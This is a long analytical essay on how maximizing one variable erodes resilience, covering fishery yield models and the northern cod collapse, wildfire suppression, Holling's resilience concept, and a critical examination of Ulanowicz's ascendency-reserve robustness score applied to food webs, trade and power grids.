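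Scott's story combines two kinds of failure. The first is a faulty measure. Timber revenue left out the villagers' losses and the condition of the soil, so revenue could rise while the forest became less useful to the people around it. Goodhart's law concerns failures of this kind. Accounting for more factors can often correct them, as in South Australia, where foresters restored the yield of a monoculture by attending to organic matter and weeds. To the extent that poor soil caused the decline in the second crop of spruce, that decline needed the same kind of correction and is weak evidence for Bateson's claim about flexibility.

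The dieback is stronger evidence because even an owner who had counted every tree and fully understood bark beetles would have had few options in 2018. The owner could fell infested trees quickly and sell them, but so many others were doing the same that prices collapsed. Spruce also meets a condition that Bateson left unstated, that the variable must be hard to bring back down. Once spruce makes up nearly all of a mature forest, reducing its share takes decades unless something kills it.

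Better measurement would have helped here too. Yield tables describe stands that survive, so a forecast based on them leaves out the risk of losing the whole stand. An owner could add that risk to the forecast, but has to choose what to plant eighty years before the harvest. Like the farmer's record of ten good harvests, the records available at planting may not include a drought like that of 2018 to 2020.

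Some foresters now plant several species because they can't predict which will do well. De Boer and Steineke describe one of them, Uta Krispin, who manages 1,200 hectares near Erfurt. She increasingly relies on a variety of trees, including wild cherry and other drought-tolerant wild fruit trees, which foresters there used to pay less attention to.

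## Maximum yield and the suppression of variation in managed ecosystems

Fishery managers usually set a new catch limit every year, whereas foresters may wait decades to learn whether a plan has worked. For much of the twentieth century, many fishery managers aimed for the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock of fish can replace year after year. This policy maximizes a single variable, and a simple model shows how much it reduces safety.

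### The largest steady catch

The standard model is logistic growth. Each year a stock of N fish grows by

G(N) = rN(1 − N/K)

where K is the number of fish the habitat can support and r is the growth rate of a stock too small to be crowded. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed, and slow again near K, where food runs short. The slope of the curve, r − 2rN/K, is zero at N = K/2, so growth peaks there, at r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4.

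In a logistic model of a fish stock with growth rate r = 0.4 a year and carrying capacity K = 1,000, the largest steady catch is 100 fish a year from a stock of 500. Suppose a manager fixes the quota at 100 and a bad winter leaves only 450 fish. The stock grows by 99, the boats take 100, and 449 remain. The decline is slow at first, with 438 fish left after ten years and 418 after twenty, but the stock falls to 282 after forty years and 18 after 47. The boats fill their quota in every one of those years.

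A lower quota lets the stock recover after bad years. With a quota of 80, growth equals the catch at two stock sizes, about 276 and 724. Between these sizes growth exceeds the catch, so a stock that falls below 724 returns to about that level as long as it stays above about 276.

| Fixed quota | Stock settles at | Stock collapses below | Largest fall it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
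| 99 | 550 | 450 | 100 |
| 95 | 612 | 388 | 224 |
| 80 | 724 | 276 | 447 |

Reducing the catch by a fifth therefore provides the whole safety margin of 447 fish, and reducing it by a twentieth provides half of it. Fish for fish, the last few added to the quota reduce the margin by far the most.

### Larkin's epitaph

The Canadian fisheries biologist Peter Larkin attacked maximum sustained yield in a 1976 speech, published the next year as "An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield". He complained that it "advocated yields too high", citing bad years among other reasons. Heavy fishing removes the older fish, so the stock comes to depend on a few young age groups and can fall sharply if breeding fails. Species also eat and compete with one another, so managers can't take the maximum from all of them at once.

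Larkin also warned that a fishery could lose its less productive populations. Suppose two salmon runs pass through the same nets. Each has a carrying capacity (K) of 500 fish, but the intrinsic growth rate (r) is 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other. The largest steady catch that preserves both runs is 80 fish a year, which requires taking 16% of each. The largest steady catch overall is 100 fish a year, which requires taking 40%, but that rate wipes out the slower run and leaves only the faster one to fish.

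That loss matters if conditions later become unfavorable for the surviving run. Daniel Schindler and colleagues estimated in 2010 that sockeye salmon returns to Bristol Bay, Alaska, varied less than half as much as they would have if the bay had held a single population instead of several hundred.

### Northern cod

The most famous collapse is that of the northern cod off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. After Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds in 1977, its managers aimed to take about a fifth of the fishable stock each year, less than the rate for maximum yield. But they overestimated the stock. They relied partly on trawlers' catch rates, which stayed high because the remaining cod gathered in dense groups and crews got better at finding them.

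If managers think there are twice as many fish as there really are, a planned catch of one fifth of the stock becomes two fifths. In the model with r = 0.4, that exceeds growth at every stock size, so the stock declines to zero.

By 1989 government scientists had recognized their mistake. Meeting the target would have required a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, but the minister set it at 235,000 to protect fishing communities. In 1992 the government closed the fishery. Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* (2026) reports 30,000 job losses.

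Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers blamed the cod collapse on overfishing in a 1994 study, while other researchers give more weight to cold water and a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat. Both explanations can be partly right, because a heavily fished stock is less able to withstand a cold spell. Canada was aiming for a catch below the maximum yield, so the collapse is better evidence that bad estimates are dangerous than that the formula is flawed.

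In June 2026 Fisheries and Oceans Canada announced that the northern cod stock was in the "healthy zone" for the first time since the closure, and raised the quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes (*Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). The conservation charity Oceana Canada objected in *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) that the department had shifted its benchmarks, and that older fish and capelin were still scarce. Two neighbouring cod stocks are in much worse condition. The department allows no directed commercial fishery for northern Gulf cod, and *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026) reported that the stock off Newfoundland's south coast is at its lowest recorded level.

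### Catches that fall with the stock

Maximum sustainable yield is still a goal in international law despite Larkin's epitaph for it, but many managers now reduce the catch when a stock falls. Canadian guidelines provisionally set two thresholds, at 80% and 40% of the stock that gives the maximum yield. Managers can allow fishing at the full rate above the upper threshold, but they reduce the rate between the two and keep catches as low as possible below the lower one.

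In the model, these thresholds are 400 and 200 fish, and the full rate is 20% of the stock. At 500 fish, the boats still catch 100. At 450, they catch 90 while the stock adds 99, so it recovers. At 250, reducing the rate in proportion would bring it to 5%, and the boats would catch about 13 fish while the stock added 75. A fixed quota of 80 would have destroyed it. The catch varies to keep the stock steady, much as Bateson's acrobat moves his arms to stay on the wire.

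This considerably weakens the case against managing for maximum yield, because the manager gets the full yield in normal years and a way to recover from bad ones. Fishing towns are worse off, though, because their income now rises and falls with the stock. The rule also depends on an accurate count. Managers who believed there were 500 fish when there were only 250 would still allow a catch of 100.

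Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, found that, on average, scientifically assessed fish stocks were growing and had reached their targets. These stocks supply about half the reported world catch. Regions with less developed management fished about three times as hard and had half the abundance. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fish populations around the world are improving* (2020), a summary from Hilborn's university, reports that abundance fell until the mid-1990s and then recovered as fishing pressure eased. Some managers now take less than the maximum yield, according to Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn (2013), in *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*.

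Countries that can afford to assess their fish differ from others in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of management. The average also hides a lot of variation among stocks, and Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) argued in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain* that the apparent recovery depends on how researchers average across them.

FAO's latest assessment, published in June 2026, covers 2,665 stocks and classes 62.4% of them as sustainably fished, though these supply 72.6% of the assessed catch by volume, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The share of stocks fished sustainably was higher, at 64.5%, in a review FAO released a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Over one third of global marine fish stocks still overfished* (2025). By region, the share ranges from 100% in Antarctic waters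 to 45.7% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea, according to MSC (2026), which runs a certification scheme for sustainable seafood.

These figures show how many stocks are large enough, but not how well they could survive a shock. FAO sets the threshold at 80% of the stock that gives the maximum yield, or 400 fish in the model. The stock that eventually collapses under the fixed quota of 100 would meet that threshold for 25 years.

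### Steadiness and resilience

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling introduced a distinction between stability and resilience that helps explain how a stock can look healthy and still be in danger. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. Resilience is its ability to absorb a disturbance and persist with the same basic relationships intact.

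Holling used the term "domain of attraction" for the set of states from which a system returns. The domain is like a bowl with a ball in it. A ball in a small, steep bowl rolls back quickly after a nudge, but it is easier to knock out than a ball in a wide, shallow bowl, which wanders more. With a fixed quota of 80, the stock's domain includes every size above 276.

Holling's main fishery example was Lake Michigan trout. From 1898 to 1940 the catch fluctuated around six million pounds a year. It rose for four years, then collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct there. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after a canal was built. Lampreys were still rare then, but fishing was probably already at the sustainable maximum, so even a few extra deaths could have been too many. Holling claimed that without the lamprey,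 some other surprise would have had the same effect.

The claim is plausible, but evidence from one lake can't establish it. The lamprey itself clearly mattered, because lake trout recovered in Lake Superior after managers poisoned lamprey larvae, restocked the lake and restricted fishing.

Holling's example of low stability with high resilience was the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that feeds on conifers in eastern Canada. It is usually rare, but there had been six major outbreaks since the early 1700s. Each killed much of the mature balsam fir and spared more of the spruce and birch, which fir would otherwise have crowded out. Young fir then grew back and eventually fed another outbreak. The populations swing widely, but the forest and the insect both persist. The cause of the outbreaks is disputed. Holling thought dry years let the budworm escape its predators, while Tomo Royama argued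 in 1984 that the outbreaks were part of a slow natural cycle.

Stability and resilience can also decline together. In the fishery model, a stock near its resting point recovers about 18% of a small shortfall each year under a quota of 80, but only 4% under a quota of 99. A manager who noticed the slower recovery would have some warning that resilience was declining. The decline is harder to notice when management also makes the system steadier.

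### A century of putting out fires

In *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, Holling and Meffe (1996) argued that managers often suppress an ecosystem's natural variation to make it predictable. This works at first, but it also makes the ecosystem less resilient, until a disturbance it could once have absorbed causes a crisis. The approach suits simple problems with clear boundaries, but Holling and Meffe thought it caused trouble when applied to complex, poorly understood systems.

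Scars in the growth rings of old ponderosa pines show that many dry forests in the western United States used to burn every five to twenty years. These fires mostly stayed near the ground, burning dead needles and killing seedlings but leaving the large, thick-barked trees alive. After huge fires in Idaho and Montana in 1910, the US Forest Service committed itself to suppressing fire. From 1935 it aimed to control every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported.

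Fire crews were very good at putting out fires, but needles and branches kept accumulating, and young trees grew tall enough to carry flames into the treetops. Suppose fuel builds up by 1 tonne per hectare a year and large trees survive any fire that burns less than 30 tonnes per hectare. Six fires at ten-year intervals burn 10 tonnes each and kill none of the large trees. If crews prevent the first five, the sixth burns the same total of 60 tonnes at once and kills the stand.

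Fire suppression can make wildfires worse even without extra fuel. Crews can put out most fires that start in mild weather, so those that escape tend to burn on hot, dry, windy days. Mark Kreider and colleagues named this the "suppression bias" in 2024. In their simulations, this bias made fires more severe independently of fuel and climate.

Fire suppression explains only part of the change. Livestock had already eaten much of the grass that carried ground fires, and loggers had removed many of the large trees that could survive them. The climate has also become hotter and drier. John Abatzoglou and Park Williams estimated in 2016 that human-caused climate change had roughly doubled the area of western forest that burned between 1984 and 2015.

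The best evidence that fuel affects how severely wildfires burn comes from places where managers removed it. In 2024, Kimberley Davis and colleagues combined studies of western conifer forests and found that thinning followed by deliberate burning reduced the severity of later wildfires by more than 60%.

Holling and Meffe proposed a "Golden Rule" that managers should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation, but the right amount of variation differs between places. Lodgepole pine forests around Yellowstone burned fiercely at intervals of a century or more before anyone fought fires there, so a few decades of suppression changed them much less than forests that used to burn often. Many shrublands in southern California now burn too often, mainly because people start so many fires.

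The dry pine forests closely fit Bateson's claim that a system loses flexibility it doesn't exercise. Frequent burning kept them able to burn safely. Once the burning stopped, fuel and young trees built up, and people built houses in the forests, as they do on the flood plain below a dam.

Bateson didn't discuss the danger of letting a variable, such as fire in a forest, fluctuate again after long suppression. In 2022, two fires that the Forest Service had set to reduce fuel in New Mexico escaped and merged into the largest wildfire in the state's recorded history.

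### Cases chosen because they failed

Northern cod, Lake Michigan trout and the western pine forests are famous because something went wrong, so they show that steady control can end in collapse but not how often it does. Holling acknowledged that his examples were "inevitably biased", since few systems had long records and some had recovered fully from great disturbance.

Case studies of collapsed systems cannot show on their own whether suppressing variation makes collapse more likely. Suppose managers suppress variation in 1,000 systems and 50 of them collapse. Those 50 would supply many case studies, but if 50 of every 1,000 similar systems collapse without such management, suppression has made no difference to the collapse rate.

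Successful control attracts less attention than failure. The Netherlands has held back the North Sea since the flood of 1953 without a comparable disaster, though proponents of the pathology could always argue that one is still to come. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to choose controlled and uncontrolled systems before knowing which would fail, then follow both for decades. The fisheries database that Hilborn and colleagues used is closer to a fair sample because it includes successes as well as collapses, but it records only catches and abundance and not how much natural variation managers suppressed.

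## Measuring the balance of efficiency and reserve in flow networks

Fishery managers had long records of catches before the cod and the trout collapsed, but no measure of how well either system could absorb a shock. The theoretical ecologist Robert Ulanowicz spent decades developing such a measure for ecosystems, which he treated as networks of flows, such as the carbon that passes from prey to predator. In *Quantifying sustainability* (2009), Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues argued that a lasting network needs both efficient main routes and less efficient alternatives. They combined the two in a score that peaks between the extremes of pure efficiency and pure reserve.

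The paper opens with Bateson's remark that science deals mostly with things that are present, although an absence can determine whether a living thing survives. Ulanowicz and colleagues were interested in one such absence, the lack of tight organization. When several routes connect two points, the network doesn't determine which one a unit of carbon will take. They saw this looseness as a reserve that helps the network withstand the loss of a route. The idea resembles Bateson's budget of flexibility, but Ulanowicz and colleagues give a formula for it.

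### Ascendency and reserve

The calculation starts with the flows Tᵢⱼ, the amounts that pass from each part i to each part j in a given time. Their sum is the total throughput, T. Oᵢ is the total flow out of part i, and Iⱼ is the total flow into part j.

Ascendency, A, measures how much flow there is and how narrowly the network channels it:

A = Σ Tᵢⱼ log₂(Tᵢⱼ T / OᵢIⱼ)

The fraction in brackets is each flow divided by the flow that random mixing would produce. Suppose one species supplies 10% of all the flow in a network and another receives 20%. Random mixing would put 2% of the total on the link between them. If that link actually carries 10%, or five times as much, each unit of flow on it adds log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, to the ascendency.

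Reserve, Φ, measures the freedom that remains:

Φ = −Σ Tᵢⱼ log₂(Tᵢⱼ² / OᵢIⱼ)

Φ combines the uncertainty about where a unit will go, given which part of the network it is leaving, with the uncertainty about where it came from, given which part it has reached. If every part has only one supplier and one customer, Φ is zero.

The two add up to the network's capacity:

C = A + Φ = −Σ Tᵢⱼ log₂(Tᵢⱼ/T)

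The ratio α = A/C is the share of this capacity that consists of organized, channelled flow. It runs from 0 to 1.

In a ring of three parts, the first part sends everything to the second, the second to the third, and the third back to the first. If the flows are equal, each unit of flow contributes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of ascendency and no reserve, so α is 1. In a complete network of three parts, every part sends equal flows to both of the others. A unit leaving any part has two possible destinations, and a unit arriving has two possible origins, so the reserve is 2 bits per unit. The ascendency is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits, per unit, so α is 0.58/2.58, or about 0.23.

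### Prawns, predators and alligators

Ulanowicz and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with part of a food web from the cypress wetlands of south Florida. Carbon passes from freshwater prawns to alligators by three routes, through turtles, large fish and snakes. The fish route is the most efficient. If efficiency alone determined which routes grew, the fish would eventually displace the turtles and snakes.

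The table compares the original network with two hypothetical ones. In the first, only the fish route remains. In the second, a disease has killed the fish, but the turtles and snakes remain and eat more prawns. Flows are in milligrams of carbon per square metre per year, and ascendency and reserve are in the same units multiplied by bits.

| | All three routes | Fish only | Turtles and snakes only |
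|---|---|---|---|
| Total throughput | 102.6 | 121.8 | 99.7 |
| Ascendency, A | 53.9 | 100.3 | 44.5 |
| Reserve, Φ | 121.3 | 0 | 68.2 |
| α | 0.31 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Carbon reaching alligators | 12.2 | 31.4 | 9.3 |

The last row, which shows how much of the prawns' carbon reaches the alligators in each arrangement, isn't in the paper but follows from its totals, which imply that the prawns supply about 90.4 units in every case. The fish-only network delivers more than two and a half times as much carbon as the original, so there is a strong case for it as long as the fish stay healthy, but if they die, the alligators get nothing. With turtles and snakes present, losing the fish reduces the alligators' supply by about a quarter and the reserve by nearly half.

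Ulanowicz and colleagues chose these extreme cases to make a point. The favorable outcome assumes that the turtles and snakes eat all the prawns that the fish used to eat. Whether they could depends on their appetites, numbers and breeding rates, which the formula for Φ does not include.

### A curve with a movable peak

If networks with almost no ascendency or almost no reserve both fail, a robustness score should be zero at each extreme. An earlier proposal multiplied A by Φ. For a fixed capacity, this product peaks when the two are equal, at α = 0.5. Ulanowicz and colleagues objected that nothing about ecosystems requires the best balance to be an equal split. They also wanted a logarithmic formula like those of the other measures, so they replaced 1 − α, the share of reserve, with −log α. Both expressions are zero when α is 1 and rise as α falls.

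With natural logarithms, the simple form of the score is

F = −α ln α

The slope of F is −ln α − 1, which is zero when ln α = −1. F therefore peaks at α = 1/e, or about 0.37, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. The height of the peak is also 1/e, so multiplying F by e gives a score between 0 and 1.

This peak has no more biological basis than the one at 0.5, since it comes from using −log α in place of 1 − α. Ulanowicz and colleagues acknowledged this and added an exponent, β, that can move the peak:

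F = −e α^β ln(α^β)

The score now peaks where α^β = 1/e, or α = e^(−1/β). The best α is 0.37 when β = 1, 0.61 when β = 2, and 0.14 when β = 0.5. The formula can fit any optimum between 0 and 1, so its only empirical content is the choice of β. Ulanowicz and colleagues chose 1.288, which puts the peak at 0.46. They then defined robustness, R, as the throughput multiplied by F.

The choice of β affects the result even in the prawn example. With β = 1.288, the network's robustness rises from 92.8 to 98.0 after the fish die. The smaller network scores higher because its α is closer to 0.46, although it has lost its most efficient route and almost half its reserve. With β = 1, robustness falls slightly, from 101.1 to 99.4. Three linked routes are only a fragment of an ecosystem, so these figures are weak evidence about the wetland. But they show that a network can lose a group of predators and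 deliver about a quarter less carbon to the alligators, and still get a higher robustness score.

### The window of vitality

The value of 0.46 comes from the shape of a region on a graph. Ulanowicz and a colleague, Alexander Zorach, had earlier plotted a collection of food webs using two numbers derived from A and Φ. If A and Φ are in bits per unit of flow, these are

n = 2^A and c = 2^(Φ/2)

The number of distinct roles in the network, such as plant, grazer and predator, is roughly n, and the effective number of links per part is c. A ring of three equal flows has n = 3 and c = 1. The food webs all had n between 2 and 4.5 and c between 1 and about 3.01, while networks randomly assembled by computer were scattered much more widely. Ulanowicz and colleagues named this range the "window of vitality".

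Ulanowicz and colleagues had a reason for three of its four sides. If c were below 1, the network would be in separate pieces. If n were below 2, it would lack the complementary processes that any ecosystem needs, such as plants building up organic matter and other organisms breaking it down. The upper limit on n is the least well justified. Food chains seldom have more than about five links, for reasons ecologists don't fully understand, and none of the webs came close to n = 5, so they chose 4.5 and admitted that it was arbitrary.

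The upper limit on c comes from a theorem about stability. In 1972 the physicist Robert May showed that a large system whose parts interact at random is likely to be stable only if s√(mp) is less than 1, where s is the typical strength of an interaction, m is the number of parts and p is the fraction of possible links that exist. This challenged the belief, common among ecologists in the 1960s, that more diverse ecosystems are more stable. For example, a system with 40 species and an s of 0.3 is probably stable if a quarter of the possible links exist, because s√(mp) is 0.95. Raising that fraction to half increases s√(mp) to 1.34, which makes the system probably unstable. Ulanowicz (2013), in *Circumscribed Complexity in Ecological Networks*, explains how he turned this condition into a limit on links per part of e^(3/e), or about 3.01.

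On this reading, May and the earlier ecologists were each right about part of the window. Adding links to a sparse network gives it alternative pathways, while adding them near the window's upper edge makes the network unstable. This would reconcile the two views, but real food webs are not random. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* reports that in 116 food webs, stability was unrelated to the number of species, the fraction of possible links that exist or the spread of interaction strengths. *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability*, a 2025 study of marine ecosystems, notes that other field studies have found both positive and negative relationships between diversity and stability.

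One of the most detailed food webs, a 125-compartment network from Florida Bay, lies just outside the window, with a c of 3.098. Ulanowicz considers this acceptable because estimates of the flows can be wrong by a factor of two or three. That is reasonable, but errors of this size also make webs that fall just inside weaker evidence for the window.

Ulanowicz and colleagues used the centre of the window to find the best value of α, assuming that systems furthest from every edge are the most likely to last. They had no records of which ecosystems had survived or failed, and they saw no pattern in how the food webs were distributed within the window.

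The paper gives the centre as c = 1.25 and n = 3.25, and says that these values translate into α = 0.4596. They don't. From the definitions of n and c,

α = log n / (log n + 2 log c)

The printed value of c = 1.25, with n = 3.25, gives α = 0.725, but c = 2 gives 0.4595, which matches the published figure to within rounding error. Since 2 is also the midpoint between 1 and 3.01, the printed 1.25 is probably a mistake. The later calculations don't depend on it.

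More seriously, the centre of the rectangle depends on the axes and limits chosen to draw it. Because n and c are powers of 2, it would be equally natural to measure the same window in A and Φ, which would put its centre at α = 0.50. Extending the upper limit on n from 4.5 to 5 would move the original centre to 0.47. The window contains values of α from 0.24 to 1, including networks along its lower edge that have no reserve.

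### Enriching Cone Spring

Ulanowicz and colleagues also used the score to work out which flows a manager should increase. Their example was Cone Spring, a small freshwater ecosystem that ecologists often use to test network methods. Its α was 0.418, a little below 0.46, so by their standard it had some room to become more organized. At that value, an extra unit of flow adds most to robustness on the main path, from plants to dead matter to bacteria, and less on the small side routes.

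They then imitated eutrophication, in which added nutrients cause a burst of plant growth that mostly dies uneaten and feeds bacteria. They added 8,000 kilocalories per square metre per year to each flow along the main path. This raised α to 0.529, above the supposed optimum, and reversed the advice, so that an extra unit of flow was now worth most on the small side routes.

The advice depends on β. If β is 1, the best α is 0.37, and Cone Spring was already too streamlined before anyone enriched it. A manager would have needed to favour the side routes from the start.

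Oddly, the enrichment also increases the spring's robustness, which is F multiplied by throughput. With β = 1.288, F falls only from 0.993 to 0.982, or about 1%, while throughput rises by far more. For any given α, doubling every flow doubles the robustness score. The formula has an optimum for the balance between ascendency and reserve, but it treats more throughput as always better, and Bateson thought no biological value worked that way.

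### How closely real food webs cluster

Ulanowicz and colleagues doubted their figure of 0.46. They had too few food webs to estimate β precisely. Almost all the webs with an α above 0.46 were early ones with only a few compartments, and more detailed webs tended to have lower values. A colleague, Robert Christian, also pointed out that in a large set of randomly assembled networks, the stable ones approached an α very close to 1/e (about 0.37). If β is about 1, an optimum of 0.46 is too high, and a warning based on it would come too late.

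The value of α depends on how an ecologist groups species as well as on the ecosystem itself. In the prawn example, if the ecologist combines the turtles, fish and snakes into a single "predators" box, the ascendency stays at 53.9 but the reserve falls to zero, so α rises from 0.31 to 1 even though the animals' diets have not changed. Comparisons of α are therefore fair only between networks with similar levels of detail.

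Ulanowicz (2009), in *Increasing Entropy*, used the simple form of the score and plotted 48 food webs on its curve. Most were near the peak. Among the 17 webs with more than 12 compartments, the lowest score was 0.954 out of 1. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so a wide range of α, from about 0.26 to 0.485, gives a score at least that high. As Ulanowicz notes, the points lie exactly on the curve because he calculated each score from α. The graph therefore shows where the food webs fall on the curve but doesn't independently measure how robust they were.

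Later summaries give a narrower range. Ulanowicz (2019), in *Information Across the Ecological Hierarchy*, puts the cluster between 0.35 and 0.45, which excludes the earlier optimum of 0.46, and calls this interval the "window of vitality". *Socio-Ecological Networks* (2021) describes a natural balance of 40% order to 60% freedom and lists engineers who have used it to design power grids and water systems.

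Part of the clustering may come from how ecologists build these networks. They can rarely measure every flow in the field. Ulanowicz (2004), in *Quantitative methods for ecological network analysis*, explains that they usually estimate how much of each species is present and multiply this by published rates of feeding and respiration. For example, if a square metre of water holds tiny animals containing 150 milligrams of carbon, and such animals eat 160% of their weight a day, they consume 87,600 milligrams of carbon a year. A computer program can then divide each predator's consumption among its prey.

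One such program begins by making each flow proportional to the prey available and the predator's demand. If every species could eat every other, this rule would reproduce random mixing exactly and A would be zero. In a real web, the list of who eats whom prevents that, but the rule still spreads the flows as evenly as the list allows. Ulanowicz found no statistically significant difference between networks from this program and published ones. That supports the method, but it also means α may depend heavily on the list of who eats whom and little on how animals actually divide their feeding.

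Even measuring the cluster perfectly wouldn't answer the main question of whether ecosystems with a higher or lower α are more likely to collapse, because all of these ecosystems still existed when ecologists studied them. Ulanowicz wrote in 2013 that the value of about 0.4 was an observation, and that he could only conjecture what produced it.

The food web data did lead him to abandon one expectation, that ecosystems would become steadily more efficient as they matured, with α rising towards 1. *Benchmarking Successional Progress in a Quantitative Food Web* (2014) also notes that the one earlier field study to follow ascendency as a single natural ecosystem developed did not find the predicted rise in ascendency and fall in redundancy. This evidence counts against the idea that ecosystems maximize ascendency, whatever the best α may be.

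### Networks that can reach 1/e

Wei and Zhou (2026), in *On the existence of Ulanowicz's optimal structural resilience in complex networks*, proved that a network in which no part sends flow to itself can have an α of exactly 1/e if it has three or more parts, but not if it has two. With two parts, everything that leaves one must go to the other, so the reserve is zero and α is always 1.

For three or more parts, their proof starts with a complete network of equal flows, which has an α below 1/e, and gradually changes it into a ring, which has an α of 1. Because α changes continuously, it must pass through 1/e. In a network of three parts, α equals 1/e when each part sends a little under 80% of its flow forward around the ring and the rest backward.

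The proof would work equally well for any other value between 0.23 and 1, so it doesn't show that 1/e is the best value. If each part sends 88% forward and 12% backward, for example, α is about 0.5, the optimum under the older formula that multiplied A by Φ. Wei and Zhou present attainability only as a precondition for using 1/e as a design target, and they are right that an impossible target would be useless. Their claim that 1/e is best relies on the ecological evidence and on the assumption that natural selection has pushed ecosystems towards a good balance.

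### Routes in use and routes to spare

Ulanowicz and colleagues hoped that their measure would give conservationists a theoretical reason to protect biodiversity. For that, reserve would have to rise with the variety of species, but it need not. For example, five species that each eat only the next one in a ring have no reserve. Ulanowicz (2018), in *Ecosystem Network Data Used for Correlations*, published the data from a comparison of reserve and biodiversity in 25 food webs, which found that reserve was only weakly related to standard indices of biodiversity. However, he could estimate a web's reserve fairly well by combining the amount of each species with a list of what it eats. This result may be partly circular, since ecologists use the same kinds of information to estimate the flows from which reserve is calculated.

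Reserve also differs from what Bateson called flexibility, which is uncommitted potential for change. The formula for Φ counts only actual flows, so an unused route adds nothing. Suppose ten lines connect two towns in Bateson's telephone exchange. Φ is at its highest for that amount of traffic when all ten are equally busy, but the next caller can't get through. If only one line is busy, Φ is zero, although the exchange can take nine more calls.

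A small flow through turtles is good evidence that the route exists, and may be the best available in an ecosystem. To know how much flexibility the route provides, an ecologist would also need to know how much more it could carry. Engineers often know this for a power line, but nobody knows how many prawns the turtles in a Florida swamp could eat.

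## Tests of the efficiency and reserve trade-off in trade and power networks

Trade and power networks are a better test of the ecological measure than food webs, because researchers have fuller records of the flows and can simulate failures. Most studies of these networks use the simple form of the measure, −α ln α, which peaks at about 0.368 when α is 1/e. A high score is evidence of robustness only if networks with higher scores do better when something goes wrong, and few studies have checked this.

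### World trade and the 2009 recession

Kharrazi, Rovenskaya and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the sustainability of economic resource networks*, applied the measure to six networks. Three covered trade in oil, iron and steel, and virtual water, which is the water used to produce traded goods. The others covered world commodity trade, and commodity trade and foreign investment among a group of large economies. Using ecosystems as the benchmark, they concluded that these networks could become more efficient without becoming less robust. That conclusion follows from the shape of the curve, since raising α raises the robustness score of any network whose α is below 1/e. It doesn't show that a more efficient network would cope better with a shortage.

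Kharrazi, Rovenskaya and Fath (2017) studied a real shock, the 2009 recession, in *Network structure impacts global commodity trade growth and resilience*. They used United Nations records of trade between countries in 97 categories of goods from 1996 to 2012. Trade generally grew faster in the more efficient networks, but these networks lost more growth after the shock and regained less of it. Networks with more redundancy, the paper's term for reserve per unit of flow, lost less growth and recovered better.

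That supports the value of reserve but counts against the score. Most of the trade networks were on the redundant side of the peak, where a more efficient network gets a higher score, so if efficient networks suffer more in a recession, the networks at greater risk get the higher scores. Trade in rubber, for example, averaged 0.66 bits of efficiency and 5.63 of redundancy, which gives an α of 0.11 and a score of 0.24. Trade in live animals averaged 1.77 and 2.99, which gives an α of 0.37 and almost the maximum score.

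Evidence from one recession isn't enough to settle the question, because these goods differ in many ways besides the shape of their trade networks. Trade is also measured in dollars, so a fall in price looks like a loss of trade. Crude oil, for example, was on average more than a third cheaper in 2009 than in 2008. Kharrazi and colleagues warned that prescribing a best score for an economy may be neither possible nor desirable.

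### Four staple crops

Wei and Zhou (2025), in *Dynamic structural resilience of international staple food trade networks*, calculated the score for trade in maize, rice, soybeans and wheat from 1986 to 2022. Rice scored best and soybeans worst. They attributed the low soybean score to the concentration of exports, since Brazil and the United States supplied about 87% of the total in 2022.

The formula penalizes the soybean network for low efficiency, which it treats as too much reserve. Concentration is also a sensible concern, but the formula doesn't penalize it here. Suppose, as an invented example, that one country exports equal amounts to eight importers. Knowing where a shipment came from doesn't help predict where it is going, so α is 0 and the whole capacity, 3 bits per unit of flow, counts as reserve. Yet if the exporter's harvest fails, all eight importers lose their supply. They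 would be much safer with ten exporters that each supplied all of them equally, but α and the score would be 0 in both cases.

Wei and Zhou also removed countries and trade links, but they judged the damage by recalculating the same score, so this was not an independent test. The soybean score rose when they removed China, the United States or Brazil, the three largest traders. In the 2022 data, the soybean network reached the maximum score when they deleted its largest 6% of links, the maize network at 5% and the wheat network at 21%. A small number of links dominate the trade, so a government that used the resulting networks to guide trade policy, as Wei and Zhou suggest governments could, would cut off the shipments that feed the most people.

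Other researchers have simulated shocks without using the score. *Structural robustness of the international food supply network under external shocks* (2025) measures how much of the network stays connected as shocks accumulate. As with the score, soybeans have the least robust network of the four crops.

*Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants of economies' food supply robustness* (2026) estimates an outcome closer to what matters to people, which is how much of its food supply each other country keeps after simulated production losses in major producing countries of up to 1% of world output. As the title indicates, this depends mainly on how much a country imports and how much it grows per person. α is a single number for the whole network, so it does not show how these factors differ between countries.

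### Power grids with extra lines

In *An Ecological Robustness-Oriented Approach for Power System Network Expansion* (2021), Huang, Mao and colleagues used a computer program to choose new power lines that would maximize the score, then simulated failures. One of their test cases was a standard model grid with 24 buses, the points where lines, generators and users connect. They removed one, two or three components at a time and counted violations (lines over their limits or voltages out of range) and unsolved cases, in which the calculation found no workable state for the grid.

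The table shows the results with three components removed, for designs that kept the original generator settings.

| New lines | Score | Violations | Unsolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original grid) | 0.3362 | 6,627 | 148 |
| 12 | 0.3446 | 6,206 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.3464 | 4,366 | 12 |
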